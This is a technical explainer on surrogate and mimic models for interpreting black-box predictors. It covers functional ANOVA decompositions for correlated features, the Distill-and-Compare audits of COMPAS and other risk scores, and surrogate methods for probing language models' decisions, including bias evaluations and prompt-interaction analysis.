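For the twins, the set of linear students with an R² of at least 0.98 forms an ellipse 14 times as long as it is wide. Its long axis runs from the student x₂ to the student 2x₁ − x₂. The weight of x₁ can range from 0 to 2 and the weight of x₂ from −1 to 1, but the two must add up to nearly 1. Fidelity therefore determines the twins' joint effect quite precisely but barely constrains their separate effects.

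Zhong and colleagues calculated the smallest and largest importance each feature could have among models whose loss was within 1% of the best model's. In a diabetes dataset, blood glucose was important in all of these models. A jump in the blood pressure curve was much less certain, because the curve fell steadily in another of these models.

They also examined a deep dip near 330 in the curve for the oxygen measure in the intensive-care data. Of 10,000 good models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a curve that jumped down at this point, and some of the others had one that jumped up. The step contained only about one patient in 8,000, so its height hardly affected the loss. Far more patients must have had the imputed value of 332, so the step can't have contained them, and this dip is probably not the drop that the comparison of nine algorithms found.

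Both studies fitted models to real outcomes. The same ambiguity can arise in a student, because it comes from the features rather than the labels. But a teacher's outputs contain no random noise, so an analyst can require a much closer fit. If the twins' student must have an R² of 0.9998 instead of 0.98, the weight of x₂ has to be between −0.1 and 0.1. A student can fit this closely only if the teacher is almost additive, though, and many networks aren't. More importantly, an analyst can run a network on new inputs, whereas nobody can change one measurement of a past patient and observe a new outcome.

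### Decompositions for dependent features

Another approach is to choose a rule that allows only one answer. For independent features, functional ANOVA does this by requiring each term to average to zero over any of its features. In 2007, Giles Hooker extended this to dependent features with the generalised functional ANOVA, which requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. For example, the term f₁₂ must be uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone and every function of x₂ alone. Two main effects may still be correlated with each other, so the twins' network gets the correct curves, x₁ and zero.

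The answer depends on the population as well as the network. Suppose a network multiplies two normally distributed features. If they are independent, both curves are flat and the whole output is an interaction. With a correlation of 0.99, each curve is almost exactly half the square of its feature, because

x₁x₂ = ½x₁² + ½x₂² − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

and the last term hardly varies. An additive student made of these curves has an R² of 0.9999. But if x₁ changes from 1 to −1 while x₂ stays at 1, the network's output falls from 1 to −1 and the student's doesn't change. Correlation has hidden a pure interaction so well that the fidelity score gives no sign of it.

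*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) assumes that features are confined to a fixed range and that the density of the data is bounded away from zero everywhere within it. Under this condition, the decomposition is unique, and every term involving a feature the network ignores is zero. This is because a decomposition using only the features the network does use also satisfies the rule for the full set of features, so it must be the unique answer. The condition is demanding because it requires every combination of values to be possible, including 22-year-olds with thirty years in the same job. The full decomposition is also large, with more than a million terms for 20 features.

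Ferrere and colleagues derive explicit basis functions, which turns the decomposition into a least-squares problem, and then keep only the main effects or the main effects and pairs. On six datasets, the shortened decompositions reproduced 88% to 99% of the variance in a neural network's outputs. For three of the networks they kept only main effects, which makes the result an ordinary least-squares additive student with polynomial-based curves. Shortening the decomposition loses the guarantee about features the network ignores. In the paper's test with a known answer, an irrelevant feature still got a contribution near zero, but no two features in that test could have a correlation above one third. The paper doesn't analyse the statistical error of its estimates.

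Schmid, Köhler and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, consider Hooker's version hard to compute and propose a rule called stacked orthogonality. It works on whole levels: the sum of all the pair terms must be uncorrelated with the sum of all the main effects, and so on upwards. The method has three steps:

1. Run the teacher on a sample of rows.
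2. Fit a neural additive model to the teacher's outputs, with subnetworks for single features, pairs and larger groups. Average several fits with different initial weights.
3. Start with the largest groups. Find the part of their sum that smaller groups could explain, and move it down. Repeat for each level until only the main effects are left.

The researchers don't train the model on real outcomes or try to prevent overfitting, because they want it to match the teacher as closely as possible. Since each level is uncorrelated with the levels below it, the variance of the output is the sum of their variances. In a random forest that predicts the biological condition of streams around Chesapeake Bay, main effects accounted for 91% of the variance.

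Moving everything possible into the main effects makes their sum the closest additive copy of the teacher, but can assign an effect to a feature the teacher never uses. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The teacher outputs their product, and a third feature, x₃, matches that product in 90% of rows. Hooker's rule gives x₃ a flat curve and leaves the product as an interaction. The stacked method gives x₃ the curve 0.8x₃, which explains 64% of the variance, and its pair terms have to cancel that curve. An additive student trained in the usual way would also learn 0.8x₃.

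The stacked rule is better for predicting the network's outputs from one feature at a time, and Hooker's is better for finding out which features the network uses. If two features are exact copies, neither rule can separate their curves.

### Testing the students against the teacher

An analyst who can run the network can check the disputed features by changing one at a time. In the twins example, raising x₂ by 0.1 leaves the network's output unchanged, while the student x₂ predicts a rise of 0.1. This change is within the normal gap between the twins, so the altered row is still realistic. Such a small change is enough because the network is deterministic. A tree ensemble may need a larger change, since its output stays constant until a feature crosses a split.

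The analyst can also add altered rows to the transfer data. Randomly shuffling x₂ in 5% of the rows lowers the R² of the student x₂ from 0.98 to 0.88, while the student x₁ still fits perfectly. However, shuffling any column can create impossible rows, which could distort the student's curves if the network were more complex.

Refitting the student on random resamples of the rows helps show which features need such a check, as it does for local lassos. If two features' weights move in opposite directions across the refits while their sum stays the same, the features probably carry nearly the same information, and the analyst can report their joint effect. But stable weights can still be wrong, because a penalty on squared weights would split the weight almost equally between two such features in every resample, even if the network used only one of them.

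It is therefore worth comparing students with different biases, such as a tree student with a spline student, as for a suspicious jump, or a lasso student with one trained using a squared penalty. The analyst can then look for inputs on which the students' outputs differ most and run the network there. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the four students in the table give 1, 0, −1 and 3, so one run is enough to choose between them.

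An auditor with a fixed file of scores can still resample the rows and compare students, but can't settle a disagreement between them. That would require scores for rows in which the correlated features differ substantially. The file contains almost no such rows, and the students agree closely on the others.

A large file can narrow the range of possible weights, but only if nothing else in the score is related to the gap between the twins. Suppose the score is x₁ plus a part that the student can't reproduce, with a variance of 0.1. If this part has a correlation of just 0.1 with the gap, and none with the sum of the twins, the best linear student has weights of 1.22 and −0.22. The error is this large because the gap varies so little that fitting even a weak signal takes a large weight. More rows would only make the estimates of these wrong weights more precise. The auditor couldn't tell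 from the file that the score doesn't use x₂, and if x₂ were race or a close correlate of it, the −0.22 could look like evidence of discrimination.

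## Auditing a scoring system by comparing its copy with real outcomes

An auditor who has only a file of scored cases can't tell which of two correlated features a score uses. However, the file often records what happened to the people afterwards. An ordinary validation study uses these outcomes to check how well a score predicts. For example, the 2026 *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* reviews the tool's accuracy and reliability in one jail over four years. But a score can predict well overall and still overstate the risk for a particular group.

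Tan and colleagues proposed an audit method, Distill-and-Compare, to find such errors by comparing a mimic model with an outcome model feature by feature.

### Two models from one file

The auditor starts from a file of past cases, which may come from a different population than the one the score's developers used. The procedure has six steps:

1. Check whether the score has a straight-line relationship with the log-odds of the outcome. If it doesn't, transform it until it does.
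2. Train the mimic model, an additive model, on the scores, using squared error.
3. Train the outcome model on the same rows and features, with the real outcomes as labels.
4. For each feature, subtract the outcome model's curve from the mimic model's curve and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
5. Test whether the file lacks an important feature that the score used.
6. Look for an explanation of every difference that is too large to be chance.

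Suppose the mimic model of a lender's score adds 0.6 logits for a short credit history and the outcome model adds 0.2. The difference of 0.4 means that, relative to other borrowers, the score puts these people's odds of default about 50% higher than the actual defaults justify.

Both models are additive models made of boosted trees. Because they belong to the same class, part of any distortion from the fitting method appears in both curves and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Tan and colleagues add that many models have no obvious way to be subtracted. For example, two decision trees that split on different features have no matching parts.

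This method compares the two models on every feature in the file, so auditors can find a problem they weren't looking for. Auditors often test just one or two protected features, such as race, that they chose in advance. With this method, they also include race and sex in both models, even if the score doesn't use them.

### Putting the score on the outcomes' scale

Step 1 is necessary because developers can stretch or squeeze a score's scale however they like. The Chicago police scored people up to 500 on their risk of involvement in a shooting. The actual risk barely rose with the score below 350, then rose sharply above it. If a mimic were trained on the raw score, much of its training would go toward fitting differences between scores of 150 and 250, which reflect almost no difference in actual risk.

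To calibrate such a score, the auditor fits a curve that can only rise to the log-odds of the outcome at each score, then replaces each score with the curve's height at that point. If 5% of borrowers with a score of 20 default and 12% of those with a score of 30 do, their new labels are −2.94 and −1.99. Tan and colleagues did this for Chicago and for Lending Club, an online lender. They did not calibrate COMPAS or a stop-and-frisk score because both already had a linear relationship with the log-odds.

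Even if the relationship is linear, COMPAS points must be converted to logits, and one point might be worth 0.2 logits or 0.4. The paper doesn't explain how it converted the COMPAS curves, so the direction of a difference in the COMPAS comparison is more trustworthy than its size.

Calibration also hides errors that affect every applicant equally. If a lender's score doubled everyone's odds of default, calibration would remove the doubling and the audit would miss it. The comparison can only show that a score is too high for some people relative to others.

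*Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, an earlier version of the study by Tan, Caruana and colleagues, used a clearly weaker method than calibration. It centred each curve and divided it by its own standard deviation, which removes the size of the effect along with the units. A feature with two values, such as sex, always ends up with the same two heights, so the comparison can only show whether the two models agree on the direction of the effect.

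### How wide the intervals should be

Two fitted curves always differ a little. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, Tan and colleagues use nested resampling:

1. Set aside a random 15% of the rows as a test set.
2. Split the other rows at random into a training set (70% of the file) and a validation set (15%), and train both models. Do this L times and average the curves.
3. Repeat the first two steps K times, which gives K averaged versions of each curve.
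4. At each value of a feature, calculate how much the K versions vary.

The variance of the difference between the two curves is then

Var(mimic − outcome) = Var(mimic) + Var(outcome) − 2 Cov(mimic, outcome)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance in each direction. The covariance term is why both models use the same splits. If an unusual set of rows raises both curves, the difference between them hardly changes.

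Suppose the standard errors at age 19 are 0.10 for the mimic and 0.20 for the outcome model, with a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then 0.17, so a difference above 0.34 is significant. But the two curves' separate intervals overlap until the difference reaches 0.59. The paper often cites overlapping intervals as a sign that the COMPAS models agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant.

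The variance estimate that Tan and colleagues describe as conservative may well be too small. Two random samples that each contain 85% of a dataset's rows share most of those rows, so their results vary less than results from two new groups of people would. For a simple average, the variance between such samples is 0.15/0.85, or 18%, of the true sampling variance. The intervals would then be 42% as wide as they should be, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the right value only about 59% of the time. Samples of half the rows would give the correct variance. Boosted curves aren't simple averages, and a small L adds some variance, so the real shortfall may be milder. Still, borderline differences deserve more doubt than the published intervals suggest.

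The intervals also apply to one value at a time. If two curves were truly identical at 50 ages, accurate 95% intervals would still show a difference at two or three of them on average.

### Two scores with known inputs

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on a score with known weights, Goel and colleagues' three-feature stop-and-frisk score, which they applied to 126,457 stops from 2012. The mimic model recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave zero to every other feature. This was an easy test because the score is exactly additive, contains no noise and uses only features in the dataset.

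The Chicago police released 16 features and said that their score used eight of them. The mimic model's curves varied for those eight and were nearly flat for the other eight, which included race and sex. In the outcome model, the unused features helped predict shootings, so a mimic that simply picked up patterns in the outcomes would have used them too. This is good evidence that a mimic can separate used from unused features when the data include all the used ones, although only the police's own statement confirms which features the score used.

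### What the audits of COMPAS and Lending Club found

The COMPAS file covers 6,172 defendants from Broward County and has six features. On the number of prior offences, the mimic and outcome models largely agreed. They differed in four other places:

- At ages 18 and 19, the mimic predicted low risk, while the outcome model put risk at its highest.
- Above age 70, the two curves' intervals no longer overlapped.
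- The mimic gave African Americans a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes did.
- The mimic gave women a higher risk and men a lower one than the outcomes did.

Only about 185 defendants (3%) were between 18 and 20, and about 31 (0.5%) were over 70. The earlier version of the study found too little evidence of a disagreement above 70. That more cautious reading seems right, because the group is so small and the intervals are probably too narrow.

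Tan and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may predict low risk for teenagers because it can't represent interactions. When they added pair terms to an additive model, they found that very young age interacted strongly with sex, charge degree and length of stay. A score without interactions might have to lower the risk of all teenagers to get some of them right. This explanation seems unlikely, because an additive outcome model can't represent interactions either, and it put the youngest of the same defendants at the highest risk.

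A simpler possible cause of the difference for women is that the score leaves out sex, a protected feature. If women are re-arrested less often than men with the same record, any score that ignores sex will overestimate women's risk of re-arrest.

For Lending Club, Tan and colleagues used loans from 2007 to 2011 and examined the interaction between loan year and home ownership. In both models, a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than later. The effect reached about 0.2 logits in the outcome model, enough to raise a default risk of 15% to about 18%, and was much smaller in the mimic. They suggest that Lending Club updated its score slowly.

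Hindsight could produce the same pattern, because the outcome model learned from defaults that happened after Lending Club had graded the loans. Even a score updated weekly could not have used them. The data also include only loans that Lending Club financed, so the comparison doesn't cover the applicants it turned down.

In the earlier version of the study, the Lending Club mimic had nearly flat curves for income and loan purpose, and the researchers mistakenly inferred that the score probably ignored both. The mimic also rose steeply with the loan's interest rate, which Lending Club sets according to the grade. Because a mimic can predict the grade from the rate with little other information, the curve for income would be nearly flat even if the grade depended heavily on income. Auditors should remove any feature that is set based on the score.

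### Testing for missing features

Tan and colleagues compare the two models' errors to find out whether the file lacks an important feature that the score used. Suppose COMPAS counts drug use, and drug use also predicts re-arrest, but the file doesn't include it. The mimic and the outcome model will then both make predictions that are too low for drug users. Errors that tend to occur for the same people are therefore a sign of a missing feature.

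The table gives each mimic's root-mean-square error and the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation between the two models' errors. The scales differ between rows, so only errors in the same row are comparable.

| Score and its range | Linear | Additive | With pairs | Random forest | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
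| Chicago (0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Stop-and-frisk (0–5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Only COMPAS shows clear evidence of a missing feature. Its scores have a standard deviation of 2.8, so the copy's error of 2.0 leaves about half of their variance unexplained. A random forest, which can represent complicated interactions, did no better than an additive model, so a more flexible copy would not help.

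More data would not help much either. Tan and colleagues found another 3,000 people with COMPAS scores but no recorded outcomes. Adding them to the mimic's training data lowered the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. Together with the random forest result, this makes missing inputs the most likely reason for the poor copy.

The paper also suggests that several of the scores may be simple, because linear models mimicked them well. For Chicago, however, the random forest's squared error was 28% lower than that of the additive model with pairs, which suggests that the score, or the way the police processed it, involves interactions among three or more features.

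A correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 is not negligible here, because individual outcomes contain so much chance that a high correlation is impossible. If the test uses signed errors and the risk of re-arrest is near one half, an increase of one standard deviation in the mimic's error is associated with a change in the log-odds of re-arrest of about twice the correlation. A correlation of 0.12 then corresponds to an increase of about 0.24 in the log-odds, or 27% higher odds of re-arrest.

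The paper's notation, however, suggests that the test compares the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs, which would make it less sensitive. When the outcome model predicts a risk of 0.5, its error has a size of 0.5 whether or not the person is re-arrested, so the size gives no information. About 46% of the people in the COMPAS file reoffended, so many predictions are probably close to 0.5. If so, the positive result for COMPAS is more convincing, and the results near zero for the other scores are less reassuring.

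The test can also miss the feature an auditor would most want to find, because it detects only features that both affect the score and predict the outcome. If a lender's score penalised people for their first names, and names had nothing to do with default, the mimic would make errors, but they would be unrelated to the outcome model's errors, so the test would miss the feature. The test can also raise a false alarm, since two additive models can both miss the same interaction.

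### When a difference isn't the score's fault

Features missing from the audit data can make the mimic and the outcome model differ even if the score is perfect. Suppose the true log-odds of re-arrest are the sum of two unrelated features, each equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the score is exactly this sum. The audit data contain only the first feature. The mimic's curve correctly runs from −1 to 1, because the second feature's contribution to the score averages to zero. The outcome model averages probabilities instead. People with a first feature of 1 have a risk of either 0.88 or 0.50, which averages 0.69, or 0.80 in logits. Its curve therefore runs from −0.80 to 0.80, and the auditor might conclude that the score exaggerates the first feature.

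The opposite problem occurs when the file has features that the score doesn't use. Suppose the log-odds of default are x₁ + x₂, both features have a standard deviation of one and their correlation is 0.5. A lender that isn't allowed to use x₂ will do best with a score of about 1.5x₁. The mimic then has a slope of about 1.5 for x₁, while the outcome model, which uses both features, has a slope of 1, even though the lender has used x₁ as well as it could. The earlier version of the study recommends training the outcome model twice, once on all the features and once on only those the score uses. Here the second outcome model also has a slope of about 1.5, which matches the mimic's.

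The recorded outcomes can be biased. Crime statistics record arrests, and police don't arrest every offender. If 30% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 60% of the offenders in one group and 40% in the other, the recorded rates are 18% and 12%, a difference of 0.48 logits. A score that reproduces this difference matches the outcome model perfectly, so the audit shows no problem. A score that correctly gives both groups the same risk of reoffending looks too lenient towards the first group and too harsh towards the second. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that historical discrimination may have biased the outcomes in the COMPAS data, and the method can't correct for this.

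### Does a flat curve for race clear a score?

Tan and colleagues include race in the mimic model even if the score doesn't use it. They argue that the flatness of the curve for race would show whether the score used race and whether it is racially biased despite not using it. Neither inference is reliable, because the curve depends on which other features are in the dataset.

Suppose a score adds 2 points for living in a certain district and never uses race. The district is home to 80% of one racial group and 20% of another, so the first group's scores are 1.2 points higher on average. If the file includes the district, the mimic assigns the whole effect to it, and the curve for race is flat. If the file omits the district, the curve for race has a gap of 1.2 points, even though the score and its effect on the two groups are the same in both cases.

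A flat curve therefore means only that race adds nothing to the prediction of the score once the mimic has the other features. It doesn't rule out bias through the district. The same paper explains that after a developer removes race from a model, the model can still be biased through correlated features such as income and education. If the mimic includes those features, their curves will also reflect the bias.

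The auditor can learn more by fitting the mimic with and without such stand-ins. In this example, removing the district reveals the full difference between the groups, a gap of 1.2. The gap disappears when the district is put back, which shows that the difference comes through the district. Whether the district is a legitimate reason for a higher score is a separate question, and comparing its curve with the outcomes answers only part of it. Defaults or re-arrests may justify the 2 points statistically even if a court would not accept the district as a reason.

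### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reject analyses like the COMPAS audit as "not valid" because so many inputs are missing. They think an additive model is probably the right form for COMPAS. But if age is correlated with unrecorded answers to the questionnaire, a mimic model will attribute part of the effect of those answers to age, and its age curve will be wrong.

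How much is missing depends on which items are counted as inputs. Rudin's 2018 figure of more than 130 factors refers to items on the questionnaire. equivant, the company behind COMPAS, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these items assess a person's needs and don't enter the risk score. According to Rudin and colleagues' reading of the documentation, the general score uses two ages (at the current offence and at the first arrest) and 26 items. Public data cover the four items on criminal involvement but none of the other 22, which concern education, work and substance abuse.

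Rudin and colleagues therefore tried to recover the age curve without modelling the missing items. They assumed that every other item can only raise the score and that at nearly every age somebody in the data has the lowest possible value on all of them. COMPAS is a formula, so its scores contain no random noise. The lowest score at each age should then trace the effect of age alone, even if age is correlated with the missing items. This effect combines current age and age at first arrest, because the people with the lowest scores are those whose first arrest was the current one.

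The lowest scores followed a curve rather than the straight line that the documentation implied. The curve fell by 0.84 raw-score points between ages 18 and 33 and by another 0.98 by age 70. It was highest for the youngest defendants, whereas the mimic model showed low risk at 18 and 19.

Both results could be right. Rudin and colleagues' curve falls by 0.17 between ages 19 and 22. If 19-year-olds scored 0.3 lower than 22-year-olds on the unrecorded items, perhaps because they have had less time to develop a drug problem, their average score would be 0.13 lower than otherwise similar 22-year-olds'. The mimic would then show a dip for teenagers even though the formula still counted youth as a risk. Rudin and colleagues warned about this error, but nobody outside the company can confirm that it happened.

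Their analysis of race is less convincing. They subtracted the age curve from the scores, then used criminal history, with and without race, to predict the remainder. For the general score, adding race lowered the error of boosted trees from 0.521 to 0.506 and of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562. They treat these changes as negligible and conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

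A small change in error can correspond to a sizeable effect. If race were unrelated to the other features and divided people into two groups of equal size, the improvement with boosted trees would correspond to a gap of about 0.25 points between the groups. That is more than the general score changes over four years of age, even on the steepest part of its age curve after 18. The missing items on work and education could cause this gap, so it doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. Rudin and colleagues raise the same problem of missing inputs against the mimic model, and subtracting the age curve doesn't remove it from this second step.

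Their criticism of ProPublica is stronger, because ProPublica's analysis divided age into three broad bins. In the Broward data, the median age was 27 for African American defendants and 33 for white defendants, so differences in age within a bin could look like an effect of race. This criticism doesn't apply to the mimic model, which has a flexible curve for age.

The company's reply weakened another of Rudin and colleagues' conclusions, that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history. The mimic had shown a clear effect of prior offences that matched the outcomes. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) report that the company pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the lowest scores rose more clearly with criminal involvement. The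 company also called the published formula an informal description that left out transformations of the variables. Rudin and colleagues took this as support for their claim that the effect of age is nonlinear.

Their objection to the audit rules out the claim that the mimic's curves show how COMPAS works. Distill-and-Compare can still support a more modest claim, because the mimic and the outcome model both lack the same features. Suppose unemployment is missing from the file and averages one unit higher in one racial group. If each unit adds 0.5 to the score and 0.2 to the log-odds of re-arrest, the mimic has a racial gap of 0.5 and the outcome model one of roughly 0.2, even though neither the score nor re-arrest depends directly on race. The difference of 0.3 correctly shows that, among people with the same recorded features, scores differ between the groups by more than re-arrest does.

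On this reading, the COMPAS audit found a racial disparity in the scores that the recorded re-arrests don't fully account for, but it didn't find the cause. A defendant may care mainly about the disparity, while someone who wants to repair the score needs to know which input produces it. To make that possible, the company would have to disclose the inputs or let outsiders query the model.

### Outcomes from a randomised experiment

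A score can also influence the outcomes in the data. If judges detain people with high scores, those people have less opportunity to reoffend, so the outcome model may underestimate their risk. In *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference*, Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023) avoid this problem by using data from randomised experiments.

In the main example, a blood bank texted randomly chosen people an offer of a small prize for donating. The data cover 60,000 potential donors and 34 features. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the researchers could estimate how likely each kind of person was to donate with and without the message. They trained a neural network to make these predictions, then trained one additive model to copy the network and another to predict the real donations. Both additive models used a smaller set of rows, to imitate what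 an outside auditor might have.

Single-feature curves captured about 90% of the variance in the network's predictions, and adding selected pairs of features raised this to 98.5%. This is a far closer copy than the COMPAS mimic, as expected when the file contains all of the network's inputs. The mimic and outcome models were mostly similar in how donation depends on the time since the last donation and the number of past donations. They differed on the type of donation, and a combination of sex and weight was more important in the network than in the outcome model.

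Enouen and colleagues say that the network exaggerates effects where data are scarce, such as for people over 40. The comparison alone can't establish this, because the outcome model may have missed real effects. Only about 1% of people donated, so the full dataset contains only a few hundred donors, and the outcome model was fitted to even fewer. The network's outputs don't contain the noise found in real outcomes, so the mimic can follow the network even where the outcome model has little data to learn from.

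They also used the comparison to change the network's decisions. Removing the sex-and-weight term from its predictions brought the proportions of men and women who would receive a message closer together. The smaller proportion rose from 92.4% to 98.6% of the larger, and the estimated economic benefit stayed at 2.98 yuan. Replacing the term with the outcome model's version had almost the same effect. But among the people who would get a message, men's and women's donation rates remained far apart, with the ratio between them rising only from 57.4% to 59.7%.

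Randomisation separates the effect of the message from the blood bank's choice of whom to contact. But sex, age and weight were not randomised, so the curves for those features still describe associations, and a missing feature could distort them. The network was also the researchers' own, so the experiment doesn't show how well the approach would work on a company's undisclosed score.

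## Surrogates for networks that read text and images

A student can use the columns of a table, such as income and age, as features, but text and images have no such columns. A photo classifier takes in the brightness of thousands of pixels, and a language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An analyst could fit an additive student with one curve per pixel, but the curves would mean very little because the top left pixel may show sky in one photo and fur in the next. Similarly, the fifth word of a film review may be "brilliant" or "the", and one extra word at the start shifts every later word by one position.

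Someone therefore has to choose meaningful features first. Researchers have used the facts in constructed prompts, the presence or absence of each part of a prompt, and the features the network computes in its last hidden layer.

### Varying the facts in a prompt

If a language model assesses loan applications, an analyst can write the applications from a template and record the values that fill the blanks. Each blank becomes a column in a table, and the analyst trains the surrogate to reproduce the model's decisions from those columns.

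In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used this approach on the language model Claude 2.0. They had a language model write 96 templates and kept 70. Each asks for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or order a medical test, and "yes" is always the better outcome for that person. They filled each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 prompts.

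For each prompt, the researchers rescaled the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to one and converted the result to a logit. They then fitted a mixed-effects regression:

logit = b + age effect + gender effect + race effect + adjustments for the template

The adjustments give each template its own baseline and its own demographic effects, so the main effects are averages over the 70 decisions. The result is a linear student of the model's logits with three features. The template's baseline accounts for the rest of each paragraph.

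The effects are relative to a 60-year-old white man. An effect of +1 would raise a probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.73. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over this baseline and disfavoured people over 60. When the prompts indicated race and gender only through names, both effects were smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal cut the average effect to about 0.15, and the new decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones.

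Because every combination appears equally often, age, gender and race are uncorrelated, and the student regression can't attribute one feature's effect to another. Simple differences between group averages gave nearly the same estimates. But the regression gives age a single weight, so it can't show a curve, although nine ages would be enough to fit one. It also has no interactions between age, gender and race, so it would average away an effect specific to, say, older Black women.

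### Testing the weights against known ones

Nobody knows the true weights behind Claude's decisions, so they can't confirm the regression. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this by training models to follow weights that the researchers had chosen. They also wanted to know whether the models could report these weights themselves. The experiment had four steps:

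1. Invent 100 agents, each with one kind of choice to make. For example, Macbeth chooses between flats that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Draw each agent's five weights at random from −100 to 100.
2. Fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per agent. The training examples show which option the agent prefers but never the weights.
3. Have each model make 50 new choices per agent, and estimate its weights from them with a logistic regression.
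4. In separate conversations, ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute.

For options A and B, the regression is

logit of choosing A = c + Σ wᵢ(Aᵢ − Bᵢ)/Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is the range of attribute i. The regression is thus a linear student trained on hard labels.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen weights and fitted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Fitted weights and the model's own report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
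| Fitted weights and the report of the original model, without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fitted weights and the model's report, after training on correct reports for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The fitted weights came close to the chosen ones. Fifty choices per agent can't determine five weights exactly, so even if a model followed its weights perfectly, the correlation between the two sets would be 0.92 to 0.95, by a rough calculation that assumes the attributes vary independently.

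The models' own reports were much less accurate. Their correlation with the fitted weights was 0.54, so they account for only 29% of the variance in those weights. Training on correct reports improved accuracy, even for 100 new agents whose preferences the researchers had not taught the models. For these agents, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect or have only acquired a habit of reporting correctly, but in either case researchers still need to fit the weights rather than rely on a model's reports.

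The experiment favours the regression, because the models learned from choices that followed a weighted sum. A model's ordinary decisions may include interactions or thresholds, such as rejecting every flat above a certain price. A correlation between weights wouldn't reveal either, so an analyst would have to check how many new choices the regression predicts correctly.

### Realistic cases and forgotten features

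Recent studies use more realistic cases. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) has a language model act as a recruiter on a European freelance marketplace and tests every combination of the candidates' attributes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) creates four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,007 real job postings.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in a pair differ only in the applicant's name, which is common among white Americans in one and among Black Americans in the other. Credit score, income and loan amount vary across pairs, so an analyst could compare the effect of a name with that of a better credit score. Incomes range from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million. If the study draws them independently, some applicants earning about $40,000 will request loans of about $1 million,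 and the model's decisions on these implausible cases will affect the surrogate's weights.

A regression on constructed cases can't detect the effect of a feature that nobody varied. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a loan application from a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 who asks for $3,064. The model approved the application when it was written in flawless English but rejected a version with the same finances and frequent grammatical errors, and its written reasoning cited the credit score. One pair of answers could differ by chance, but a regression on the financial details couldn't detect such an effect if every prompt came from the same well-written template.

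### Hiding parts of one prompt

To explain a single output, an analyst can use parts of the prompt, such as words, sentences or image patches, as features. The analyst replaces some of the parts with a placeholder, runs the model, and repeats this with many different selections. Each part i gets a variable sᵢ, which is 1 if visible and −1 if hidden. For a classifier, the surrogate usually copies a logit. For a model that writes text, it copies a measure of how probable the model's original answer remains when parts of the prompt are hidden.

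LIME fits a sparse linear model to data of this kind, but a sum of single words can't represent negation. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Suppose a classifier gives these logits for a positive review:

| | "fails" visible | "fails" hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **"never" visible** | 3 | −1 |
| **"never" hidden** | −3 | 1 |

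The function that fits all four is s₁ + 2s₁s₂, where s₁ stands for "never" and s₂ for "fails". The best additive surrogate is s₁ alone, which explains only 20% of the variance. It gives "fails" no weight, although hiding that word in the full sentence lowers the logit by 4.

The general solution is to add products of the variables:

S(s) = b + Σ wᵢsᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖsᵢsⱼsₖ + …

If each part is hidden independently with probability 1/2, this is the functional ANOVA decomposition applied to the versions of one prompt. Each weight is then found by multiplying the output for each version by the matching product and averaging the results.

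The difficulty is the number of products. A prompt with 100 words has about 79 million of up to five words each, too many to put into a lasso. SPEX assumes that only a few of the weights are large and that these involve only a few parts each. It finds them with carefully designed selections of hidden parts:

1. Run the model on a structured set of selections. The outputs make it possible to calculate sums of weights, with every possible weight assigned to one of 256 groups. If large weights are rare, many groups contain only one.
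2. Run the set again with certain parts switched from visible to hidden or the reverse. This changes the sign of each product that contains an odd number of the switched parts. After several such runs, the pattern of signs in a group identifies the parts that belong to its large weight.
3. Decode the pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique from digital communications. The small weights in the group act like noise on a telephone line, and the code tolerates some of it.
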